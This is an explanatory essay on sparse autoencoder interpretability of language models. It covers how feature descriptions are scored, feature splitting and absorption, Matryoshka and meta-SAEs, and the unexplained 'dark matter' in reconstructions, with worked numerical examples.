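Gao's proposed test combines all these requirements. A predictor reads the text and each feature's description and estimates how active the feature is. The SAE's decoder then rebuilds the activation from these estimates instead of the real values. The rest of the model runs on this reconstruction, and researchers measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token. If a description is too broad, the predictor marks the feature as active where it isn't, and if it is too narrow, the predictor misses places where the feature is active. Both errors make the model's predictions worse, especially for features that have more influence on the output. Gao predicted that basically all existing SAEs would do terribly.

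Gao and colleagues first tried a version that needed little compute on GPT-2 small. They replaced English descriptions with short patterns of tokens in which some positions can be any token. These patterns captured more of the model's behaviour than a method that looks only at pairs of neighbouring tokens, and larger and sparser dictionaries did better. But such patterns can express very little of what a person would understand by a concept.

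Paulo and Belrose made the first attempt here to use ordinary language. They worked on one layer of Pythia-160M and trained a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on each token. A language model, Llama 3 8B, read a one-sentence description of each feature and rated how active the feature should be on a scale from zero to ten. The ratings were far too high overall, so they rescaled them to match how often and how strongly each feature is really active.

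Even with the real feature activations, the model with the transcoder performed only about as well as a version trained on 25% of the data. Using the descriptions instead for every feature lowered its performance to that of a version trained on 10–15% of the data, which was similar to setting the output of the part the transcoder replaced to zero. An SAE trained on the residual stream of the same layer gave similar results. Using descriptions for only the best-described features was not much better than treating those features as always inactive.

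False alarms caused most of the trouble. When a feature was inactive on a token, the prediction was correct only about 80% of the time. With so many features, even 99% would be far too low, because the remaining 1% would add about 330 wrongly active features to the 32 that should be active. At 80%, about 6,500 would be wrongly active. Rescaling removed many false alarms, but it also removed many correct predictions of active features.

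This is strong evidence that one-sentence descriptions don't capture what the model computes with these features, but much weaker evidence that the concepts are alien. A person who understands a concept can still see it where it is absent once in a hundred cases, and here such errors accumulate over thousands of features. The predictor was also a fairly small language model, and the descriptions did do better than deletion with a different rescaling. Testing a more capable predictor with longer descriptions could show how much of the failure comes from the features themselves.

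### How far to trust the scores

The scores are more reliable as averages than for individual features. When Chanin ran the automated test five times on the same dictionary, with a different random selection each time, the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.004. But the test could not reliably distinguish SAEs of similar design, because scores differed as much between training runs as between designs.

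van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, looked at individual features. They scored about 250 features in each of two models, then changed one part of the procedure at a time. Their measure of reliability is

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The reliability of the scores is close to one if each feature keeps roughly the same score when the test is repeated, and close to zero if the differences between features are mostly noise. For detection scores, it was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other when the descriptions were rephrased, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when a new random set of activating passages was drawn. Under both simulation and detection, the ten features with the best scores in one draw were hardly more likely than chance to be among the top ten in another.

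The scores are based on only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each source of text, and larger samples might make them steadier. Still, a high score for one feature is poor evidence that its label is right, even when the dictionary's average score is trustworthy.

An average score can be stable and still be wrong. Chanin checked some of the other tests in SAEBench, a standard collection, against artificial data with known features. Two of them failed badly, and in some settings their scores got worse as the SAEs trained for longer. Automated interpretability couldn't be checked this way because artificial features have no text to describe. Other researchers got similar scores from untrained networks, which is another reason for caution.

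Human studies suggest that the language models that score descriptions are not the main problem. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the language model's task on 30 features, and their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against activating text, and the ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether 40 interpretations were plausible, and each agreed with the automated verdict on more than 92% of them. But agreement between people and a language model doesn't show that a description is accurate if both were given the same unrepresentative passages.

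People can also use good descriptions to predict correctly when a feature will be active. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features from a medical search model and predicted whether the features would be active on given passages. Their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. However, the features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores.

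*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a harder test, in which three people used a feature's label to choose which of two similar texts activated it. They were right 87% of the time on average with the best set of labels, but only 63% with labels from another method, compared with 50% for guessing. Some features that seem hard to describe may therefore just need a better description.

### Features that nobody can label

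*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers find out why a description fails. Some descriptions miss a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared ending, while others miss a shared topic or tone. In both cases, the feature is coherent and needs a better description. If the passages that activate the feature have nothing in common, users classify the feature as noisy and attribute the failure to the SAE.

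This is a sensible way to clean up a dictionary, but it has no category for a feature with a coherent pattern that people can't see. A researcher would probably classify such a feature as noise. To find out whether a model uses alien concepts, we need to distinguish at least four possibilities: noise, a mixture, a familiar concept too narrow to describe in a short phrase, and an alien concept.

A longer description is the simplest thing to try. If a paragraph of ordinary terms predicts the feature's activity on new text and hard negatives, the short label failed only because the concept was too narrow for it. This was true of Bricken and colleagues' base64 feature.

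When a feature is a mixture, researchers can sort the passages that activate it into groups and describe each group separately. The description "Socrates or Los Angeles" would predict very well when Zhang and Wang's imaginary feature activates. A long list is harder to interpret, because its entries may have something in common that nobody has noticed. Without its label, for example, Templeton and colleagues' backdoor feature might look like a mixture of computer code, hidden cameras and jewellery.

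If neither approach works, interventions can help distinguish noise from a concept the model uses. Turning a noisy feature up or down should have no consistent effect beyond that of a change of the same size in a random direction. A consistent effect suggests that the feature is connected to something in the model, though the absence of an effect is less conclusive. The effect itself may also be easy to describe, as it was for the reputation feature.

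A feature that has a consistent effect but no adequate description may represent an alien concept. The best test is whether people can learn the feature from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts, and then recognize it in new cases that include hard negatives (similar text that doesn't activate the feature). If people fail but a language model learns to predict the feature from the same examples, people have probably missed a pattern.

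Tian and colleagues' raters came closest to taking this test, since they worked from examples instead of labels. But they saw only features whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9, so their answers don't show whether people could learn a feature that is hard to describe.

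## Whether split and absorbed features follow human boundaries

Some features are active on nearly every example of a familiar concept but inactive on a few that seem no different from the rest. Others cover a part of a concept that has no name of its own. These boundaries would be good evidence that the model uses alien concepts if they came from the model itself, but they also depend on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary and on how strongly training penalises feature activity, so some of them may exist only in the dictionary.

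### One concept in larger and larger dictionaries

In a larger dictionary trained on the same model, several narrower features often replace one feature of the smaller dictionary. Researchers call this feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of about 1 million features, two at 4 million, and eleven at 34 million. Larger dictionaries also add concepts. The two larger ones have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, and the smallest has nothing like them.

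Bricken and colleagues compared how three dictionaries for their one-layer model represented base64 text. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for all base64 text. The one with 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. The one with 16,384 had many more.

People also distinguish letters from digits, but the model does so because of how text is split into tokens. The tokenizer puts neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another. The digit feature therefore raises the probability of digits as the next token less than the letter feature does. A person reading the same string doesn't need this rule, but it is easy to explain.

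Other splits follow subjects that people recognise. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The largest dictionary had a version for machine learning, which raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". In all these examples, the finer features are narrower human concepts or simple combinations of them, but the researchers chose examples they could explain.

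Splitting is more misleading when the general feature disappears. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for full stops, commas and question marks. The model may still use the general concept, whose direction is now part of each specific feature's direction. A researcher who finds no punctuation feature could wrongly conclude that the model has no concept of punctuation.

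### A feature for words that start with S, except "short"

Sometimes the general feature remains but has exceptions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept with a clear correct boundary. They gave Gemma-2-2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the pattern for a new word. They also trained linear probes to detect the first letter from the model's activations, then looked for SAE features that also detected it.

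In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", even though the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead.

The researchers found that feature 1085 carried the missing information. Its direction had a similarity of 0.12 to the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Turning it off had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's preference for S as the answer. If the researchers removed the S component from its direction before turning it off, the effect was no longer significant.

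Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature absorbs part of the general feature's role. The model gives the right answer for "short", so feature 6510's failure to activate on that word comes from the dictionary. A person who saw only when the feature is active might mistakenly think that the model has a strange category, words that start with S except "short".

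### Why training rewards the exception

To see how this can happen, suppose the model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). Its activation is then (1, 1) for "short" and (1, 0) for every other S word, so the model represents the general concept at full strength in every S word.

Two dictionaries can both use (1, 0) for "starts with S" but differ on "short". The clean dictionary uses (0, 1) for "short", while the absorbing one uses (0.71, 0.71), which is halfway between the two concepts. The absorbing dictionary's encoder weights for "starts with S" are (1, −1), so that feature is inactive on "short".

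| Dictionary | Token | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Other S word | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | "short" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing | Other S word | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbing | "short" | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty differs. Let 20% of tokens be other S words and 5% be "short", with λ = 0.1. The average loss is then

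clean: 0.1 × (0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) = 0.030

absorbing: 0.1 × (0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41) ≈ 0.027

Training therefore favours the dictionary with the exception. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for an SAE whose directions can have any length. They show that if a specific concept never occurs without the general one, the loss keeps falling as absorption increases from none to complete.

They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, absorption appeared. When the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, absorption was weaker, and the general feature's activity fell from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on activity but limits how many features can be active,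 so covering two concepts with one feature leaves room for another.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs, and its frequency varied widely between letters.

The count includes only clear cases, in which the probe was right, all the main features for the letter were inactive, and one other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. It probably underestimates the true rate, because it leaves out cases where several features share the general feature's role or the general feature is only weakened. The test also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

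First letters make a clean test, but results on them don't show how often absorption affects more abstract concepts. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a case that depends on meaning. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature. If such cases are common, they may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries.

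Absorption matters most when someone relies on a feature to detect something. A feature for deception could miss kinds of deception that more specific features had absorbed, and its strongest examples wouldn't reveal the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent.

### Features made of other features

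Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, researchers could avoid the odd boundaries by training larger dictionaries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give evidence against this conjecture in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and none of its units breaks down into smaller ones.

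Stitching tests whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is complete by adding features to it from a larger dictionary. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, that feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the combined dictionary includes it twice.

They did this mostly with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was missing some information altogether. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (about 43%) had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure".

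Some of the other features in the larger dictionary each resembled several features in the smaller one, as if combining them. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which can favour one merged feature over two separate ones, as in the invented example of the French contract.

To find out whether real features are combinations like this, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary. It broke each direction into about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words starting with R, and those of the feature for the Android operating system included mobile phones and Californian cities.

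GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, could usually identify a feature from descriptions of its parts. It picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The letters are probably among the parts for the same reason that feature 1085 contains "starts with S". The name "Einstein" always begins with E, so one feature can cover both the name and its first letter.

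A person's idea of Einstein also includes that he was a famous German-born scientist, so this result doesn't make the Einstein feature alien. But like the differences between random seeds, it is a reason not to treat any one dictionary as the list of the model's concepts.

The basic directions found by the meta-SAE may not be the model's own units either. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and it also favours sparse combinations. Leask and colleagues don't know whether canonical units exist. They studied only two models, and their dictionaries were all much smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

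### Dictionaries with built-in levels

If absorption comes from the way SAEs are trained, a different training objective should reduce it. Bussmann and colleagues propose the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders its features and requires the first group to reconstruct activations alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

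loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. (The full loss also includes a smaller term that prevents dead features.)

In the example of the S words, suppose "starts with S" must also reconstruct activations without the "short" feature. If it is active on "short", its reconstruction is (1, 0) and the squared error is 1. If it is inactive, its reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 2. Since 5% of tokens are "short", leaving it inactive on them now adds 0.05 to the average loss, far more than the 0.003 it saves on the sparsity penalty.

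On artificial data with a known hierarchy, a standard SAE absorbed the general features, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered them with only small errors. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises the results for Gemma-2-2B on SAEBench, where the nested Matryoshka design had substantially less absorption, splitting and merging than other designs. It also performed best or nearly best on tests such as detecting a concept with a few features, and its scores stayed steady or improved as dictionaries grew. Its reconstruction was slightly worse. According to the same paper, nesting does not fully solve these problems.

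Many of the exceptions went away when the researchers changed the SAE's training and left the language model alone. This is some of the clearest evidence about where the exceptions come from. But a Matryoshka SAE has its own assumption that general concepts should be useful without the specific ones. People often organise concepts this way, so the method could make a model's concepts look more orderly and human than they are.

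Other designs use explicit hierarchies, for example by linking specific features to a parent feature that controls them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared current approaches on visual data. The features were generally a basis for sensible hierarchies, but absorption still damaged the hierarchies, whether the general feature switched off or only weakened.

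### Boundaries as geometry

Two papers from 2026 use geometry to explain which boundaries an SAE can or will draw. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when it is cheaper for a dictionary to represent a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, with one shared feature for fruit. Zhang calls this absorption too, but here the general feature replaces the specific ones. If k members of the family are active together, and α measures how far each departs from the shared direction, the shared feature is cheaper when the penalty λ for each active feature exceeds

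λ_c = α² k / (k − 1)

For three fruits with α = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, three separate features give a loss of 0.9, while a single shared feature gives 0.3 plus an error of 3 × 0.25, or 1.05. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so the shared feature has the lower loss. The same activation can therefore yield either one "fruit" feature or three separate fruit features, depending on the λ the researcher chooses.

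Zhang also intervened on a model. Adding a family's shared direction made words for the general category more likely, while adding random directions did not. But the directions for individual members had comparable effects, so the interventions don't show that the model relies more on either level.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs and examines when a feature can activate on exactly that set. In a standard ReLU SAE, each feature's boundary is flat, so a single feature can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from all other inputs. Several features that must all be active can enclose a region, but the region can't have holes or separate pieces.

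For example, suppose a model represented temperature along a line from cold through lukewarm to hot. One feature could pick out "hot", and two features active together could pick out "lukewarm". But no set of features active together could pick out "extreme temperatures" without including lukewarm ones, although people find that concept just as easy. An SAE can therefore fail to capture a concept because its features can only pick out regions of certain shapes. For similar reasons, Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting can make features easier to interpret but does not work in every case, especially for hierarchies. Their results show what suitably chosen features could do, not what training will find.

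They also argue that a feature with no single human label may still represent one concept in the model's terms, since their definition counts any set of activating inputs as a concept. This definition helps to measure mismatches with human vocabulary, but it is very easy to satisfy. "Words that start with S except 'short'" would qualify, even though the model doesn't use that exception when it spells. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter conditions would require the model to use the distinction.

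### Two readings of odd boundaries

On a reassuring reading, much of what looks alien comes from splitting and absorption rather than from the model's concepts. The finer features are mostly narrow versions of familiar concepts, and the exceptions can arise even when the model has exactly the concept people have. Before attributing an odd boundary to the model, researchers should check whether it persists when the dictionary's size and training change, and whether the model's behaviour changes at the boundary. The exception for "short" fails the second check, because the model's behaviour does not change there.

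Splitting and absorption could also hide a foreign concept. Suppose a model had a general concept that people lack, and applied it to several hundred familiar words. A large dictionary might split that concept among features for the individual words, just as it can split punctuation marks into commas and full stops. Each feature would have a familiar label that predicted its activity well, and the foreign concept would remain only as a component that the features' directions share.

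Chanin and colleagues could find the S component in feature 1085 because they had trained a probe on words labelled by first letter. This method wouldn't work for a concept humans lack, because nobody could label examples of it. A meta-SAE might find shared components without labels, and the ones that Leask and colleagues list all have recognisable descriptions. That is mild evidence against alien concepts, but their meta-SAE left 45% of the variance in the feature directions unexplained, and an alien component could be in that part.

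## What lies in the part of the activations that dictionaries miss

Dictionaries also fail to reproduce part of the activations. Someone who thinks the readable features are a sample of an alien conceptual scheme can argue that the rest of the scheme is in the missing part, and good labels for a dictionary's features don't refute that argument. Researchers call this part dark matter, but several ordinary explanations could account for it, and at least some of them account for a share.

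### The size of the gap

Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Dead features made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary but most of the largest, which had about 12 million live features. The researchers thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with the same methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did. They also attributed some of the reconstruction error to the sparsity penalty, which shrinks feature activations and would cause error even if the dictionary contained every concept.

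Dead features were largely an engineering problem. A month later, Gao and colleagues presented a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in which only 7% were dead. They initialized the encoder's weights as a copy of the decoder's and added a term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In tests without such measures, up to 90% of the features died.

The gap remained, however. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one late layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. On the measure that earlier studies used, the same dictionary scored 98.2%. That measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero, which is enormous. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, zeroing the activations raises it to 12.0, and using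 the reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The score is then

(12.0 − 2.18) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 98.2%

These invented losses show how both results can be true. Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a rise of 0.18 can undo the benefit of most of a model's training. The comparison with a smaller training run is more informative, but it covers only the average quality of predictions. GPT-4 with the reconstruction may predict poorly in different places than a model trained on a tenth of the compute.

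Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but apparently not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the share of variance their GPT-4 dictionaries missed followed a power law in the number of features plus a constant floor. With k features active on each token, their fitted floor is

floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

This gives a floor of about 20% for k = 32 and 18% for k = 128. The researchers hadn't expected a floor, and suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, noise. The floor is an extrapolation from the dictionaries they trained, not an absolute limit. They point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature per token, by having a feature for every possible activation, but we would learn nothing from it.

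They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. We would expect this if larger models have more alien concepts, but also if they just know more about familiar subjects, such as London.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Some newer dictionaries explain far more of the variance, but massive activations can inflate this figure. These are extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few token positions. They can be mostly independent of the text, and they draw the model's attention to those positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports dictionaries that explained 99.96% of the variance in the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations place nearly all the variance along a single direction.

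Let w be the share of the variance along this direction. If the dictionary reconstructs the direction almost perfectly, then

share missed elsewhere ≈ total share missed / (1 − w)

In Qwen, everything outside the direction makes up only about 0.11% of the variance. This is the part that varies most with what the text is about, and the dictionary failed to reconstruct a third of it. That third is only about 0.04% of the total variance, so the dictionary still scored 99.96%.

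Delisle and Tan's standard dictionaries missed 12–33% of the variance outside the main direction, depending on the model. Training the dictionaries without that direction and adding it back afterwards cut the missing share by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models. Their dictionaries were small, with four features for each dimension of the activation, so larger ones would presumably do better. But the problem also affects Gemma Scope 2, a set of public dictionaries for Google's Gemma models that other researchers use. There, the share missed outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the total share missed.

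The same direction can make features look important when they aren't concepts. An SAE can rebuild it from many different sets of features, and each training run finds a different set. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan think the damage arises because these features also point partly in other directions, where they normally cancel one another out, and removing one leaves the others only partly cancelled. An unlabelled feature with a large effect on the model might therefore be a fragment of this direction, so researchers should check whether it recurs in other training runs before they suspect an alien concept.

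### Why variance is not a count of concepts

Even a correct figure for the missing variance is a poor guide to how many concepts are missing. A concept that is active at strength a on a small share p of tokens contributes about p × a² to the variance. In the following invented model, the concepts in the last two rows all have a squared strength of 10 when active, and the total variance is 100.

| Concepts | Number | How often each is active | Variance from each | Total variance |
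|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity that always varies | 1 | Every token | 60 | 60 |
| Common concepts | 300 | 1 token in 100 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Rare concepts | 1,000,000 | 1 token in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 |

A dictionary with the one quantity and all the common concepts would explain 90% of the variance but contain only 301 of the 1,000,301 concepts, or 0.03%. A dictionary that missed only the quantity would contain every other concept but explain just 40% of the variance.

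Variance is no better as a measure of computation, because computation also depends on what later layers do with each direction. Suppose two concepts are equally common, one with strength 10 and the other with strength 0.1. If the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 100, it receives 1 from the first and 10 from the second. The second concept then has ten times the effect with one ten-thousandth of the variance. Something similar happens in real models. The J-space, the part of a model's activations that is poised to be put into words, carries much of the model's function in a small share of the variance.

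SAEs are trained to minimize squared error, which favors concepts that account for more of the variance in the activations. A concept that the model represents weakly could therefore be missing from the dictionary, even if it is common and important to the model. To find out what the dictionary misses, researchers have to study the reconstruction error itself.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The most detailed study of the error is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024). They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to test how much of the error a linear map could predict from the original activation.

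Whether a linear map can predict a dictionary's error from the activation can help show where the error comes from. Suppose a dictionary has no feature for Lewisham, a London borough, but the model represents it as a direction nearly perpendicular to its other active concepts. Whenever the text mentions Lewisham, the error contains that direction at the strength it has in the activation. That strength is a linear function of the activation, so a linear map can predict this part of the error. Suppose instead that the dictionary has a Lewisham feature, but the encoder switches it off whenever its activity falls below a threshold. The error then jumps at the threshold, which no linear map can reproduce.

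Let x be the activation, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction, and B the linear map that best predicts the error x − x̂. The linear error is Bx, and the nonlinear error is whatever remains. As a share of the variance in the activations, the nonlinear part is

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

where FVU stands for fraction of variance unexplained, and R² is the share of the variance in x that the combined prediction accounts for. If a dictionary explains 80% of the variance and the linear map recovers half of the rest, for example, FVU_nonlinear is 10%.

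The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and it predicted less for larger dictionaries. In the middle layers, FVU_nonlinear stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed, so the error fell because its linear part shrank. This would happen if larger dictionaries were learning directions that smaller ones had missed.

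A simpler test was to predict the squared length of the error. Suppose x = 3y₁ + 2y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are perpendicular directions of length one and each concept always has the same strength when active. Then a probe that weights every direction by its usual strength gives

3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13

which is exactly the squared length of x. A sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should therefore have a length that a linear probe can predict. Across dictionaries, such probes predicted 70–95% of the variance in the squared length of the whole error. They did notably worse on the nonlinear part alone, which suggests that it isn't mainly a sum of concepts waiting for a larger dictionary.

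Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error, linear and nonlinear. They started from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary for which the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. Automated descriptions also predicted the activity of the linear part's features about five percentage points better than that of the nonlinear part's features.

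The researchers have a more mundane explanation for the less readable features than alien concepts. They model the error as a sum of unlearned features, dense structure that a sparse dictionary can't capture, and mistakes that the SAE itself introduces. They think the nonlinear part of the error consists mostly of those mistakes. To test their method, they used an SAE's own reconstructions as stand-ins for activations, so that they knew all the features, and added noise to imitate either dense structure or the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates of the two had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise they had added.

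This supports the explanation. However, the method did not work as expected on sums of random directions, so it depends on real activations resembling the stand-ins. The five-point difference is also small. We might expect a much larger one if the nonlinear part were full of concepts that people can't grasp, though comparing averages could hide a few such concepts.

### Rare human concepts

The best-supported explanation for much of the linear part is that dictionaries haven't yet learned many rare but familiar concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that more common concepts were more likely to have their own feature. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. After adjusting for the number of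 live features, the curve relating frequency to this chance was almost the same for all three.

The curve predicts that a dictionary will miss rare concepts. The researchers checked only human concepts, and the rarest were missing because they were rare.

If rarity is the problem, training on text where the concepts are common should help. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a small sample of physics papers to retrieve about 14 million tokens of related text from a general collection, then continued training an existing Gemma dictionary on that text. They then looked at the ten output tokens that each feature most favours. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than one trained further on general text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. This evidence is indirect, because a feature that favours a rare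 word may not represent the concept behind it.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries from scratch on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than general dictionaries of the same size, and included features for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis. The linear part of the error shrank, leaving a smaller error that was more purely nonlinear. This fits Engels and colleagues' explanation well. However, all the training text had a similar question-and-answer format, so some of the gain may have come from that uniformity rather than from medical concepts.

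Both studies show that part of the dark matter consists of familiar concepts. They can't show that all of it does, because the researchers chose the fields, and people can only collect text about subjects they already recognise, such as physics or mononucleosis. Specialised training will therefore keep turning up human concepts even if dictionaries also miss alien ones. It could still reveal an alien concept by accident, if a model used one within a field that people can name.

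### Circles and curved surfaces

Some human concepts may be hard for a dictionary to capture because of the shape in which models represent them. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle. Any single direction in the circle's plane captures exactly half of the variance, because the days are spread equally in all of these directions. A dictionary with one feature for each day would reconstruct the days perfectly. But if the model also represents times between days, a time halfway between two of them, such as the middle of the night between Monday and Tuesday, is about 26° from the nearest feature. With only one feature active, the reconstruction would miss sin²(26°), or about 19%, of the squared length. With 28 features evenly spaced around the circle, the largest such error would be about 1%.

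A larger dictionary can therefore reduce the error without learning any new concept, by dividing the circle into shorter arcs. Each arc would get its own feature, and a researcher looking at the features one by one might never notice that together they represent the week. The remaining error would be the difference between the curve and the directions that approximate it, not a missing concept.

Surfaces with more dimensions need many more features to cover them at the same spacing, so they could account for much more of the error. Templeton and colleagues think it quite plausible that models store such surfaces in superposition. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer methods that look for whole subspaces or curved surfaces instead of single directions. If these methods reconstruct much of what standard SAEs miss, and people recognise what varies along the surfaces, then the error came from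 the geometry of familiar concepts. The surfaces would be candidates for alien concepts if people could not recognise anything that varies along them.

### Features that are almost always active

SAEs are designed for features that are usually inactive, so they are poorly suited to quantities that a model represents on every token. If a model represented 500 such quantities, such as how far into the document it is or how predictable the next word seems, a dictionary that allows only 64 active features per token could not give each quantity its own feature and still represent them all. Allowing more active features doesn't solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues allowed 512 in a dictionary for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, removing a feature tended to have less focused effects on the output.

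Dictionaries contain some features of this kind. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens and, as its title indicates, treats such features as more than training faults. Other dense features may only reconstruct massive activations. Delisle and Tan note that earlier work found pairs of dense features in Gemma Scope that point opposite ways along the main direction of variance.

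Dense structure is a more promising place to look for alien concepts than rare features. People name things that are sometimes present and sometimes absent, and may have no word for a quantity that varies a little with every word they read. A model might rely on many such quantities. This is speculation, though, and the obvious examples of such quantities, like position in a document, are easy to understand. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs an additional channel for dense structure. Researchers could then test what that channel carries instead of inferring it from what the dictionary misses.

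### Encoder mistakes and noise

Even a dictionary with the right directions can reconstruct an activation poorly if the encoder chooses the wrong features or strengths. The encoder makes this choice in one quick step, and a slower search might do better. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the directions fixed and searching for the best combination for each activation. The search reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder's poor choices explain only a little of the error. The nonlinear part must come mostly from something a better search can't fix, such as slightly wrong directions.

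The remaining ordinary explanation is noise. A language model computes its activations exactly, so noise here means variation with no pattern a dictionary could learn. Interference between concepts in superposition might produce it. Gao and colleagues point out that unstructured noise would explain the floor in their results, since additional features would capture little of it.

Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction and ran the model on the result. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. This rules out the possibility that the whole error is noise with no effect on the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the nonlinear part contains concepts. That part may consist of errors the SAE introduced, in which case adding it back would cancel them.

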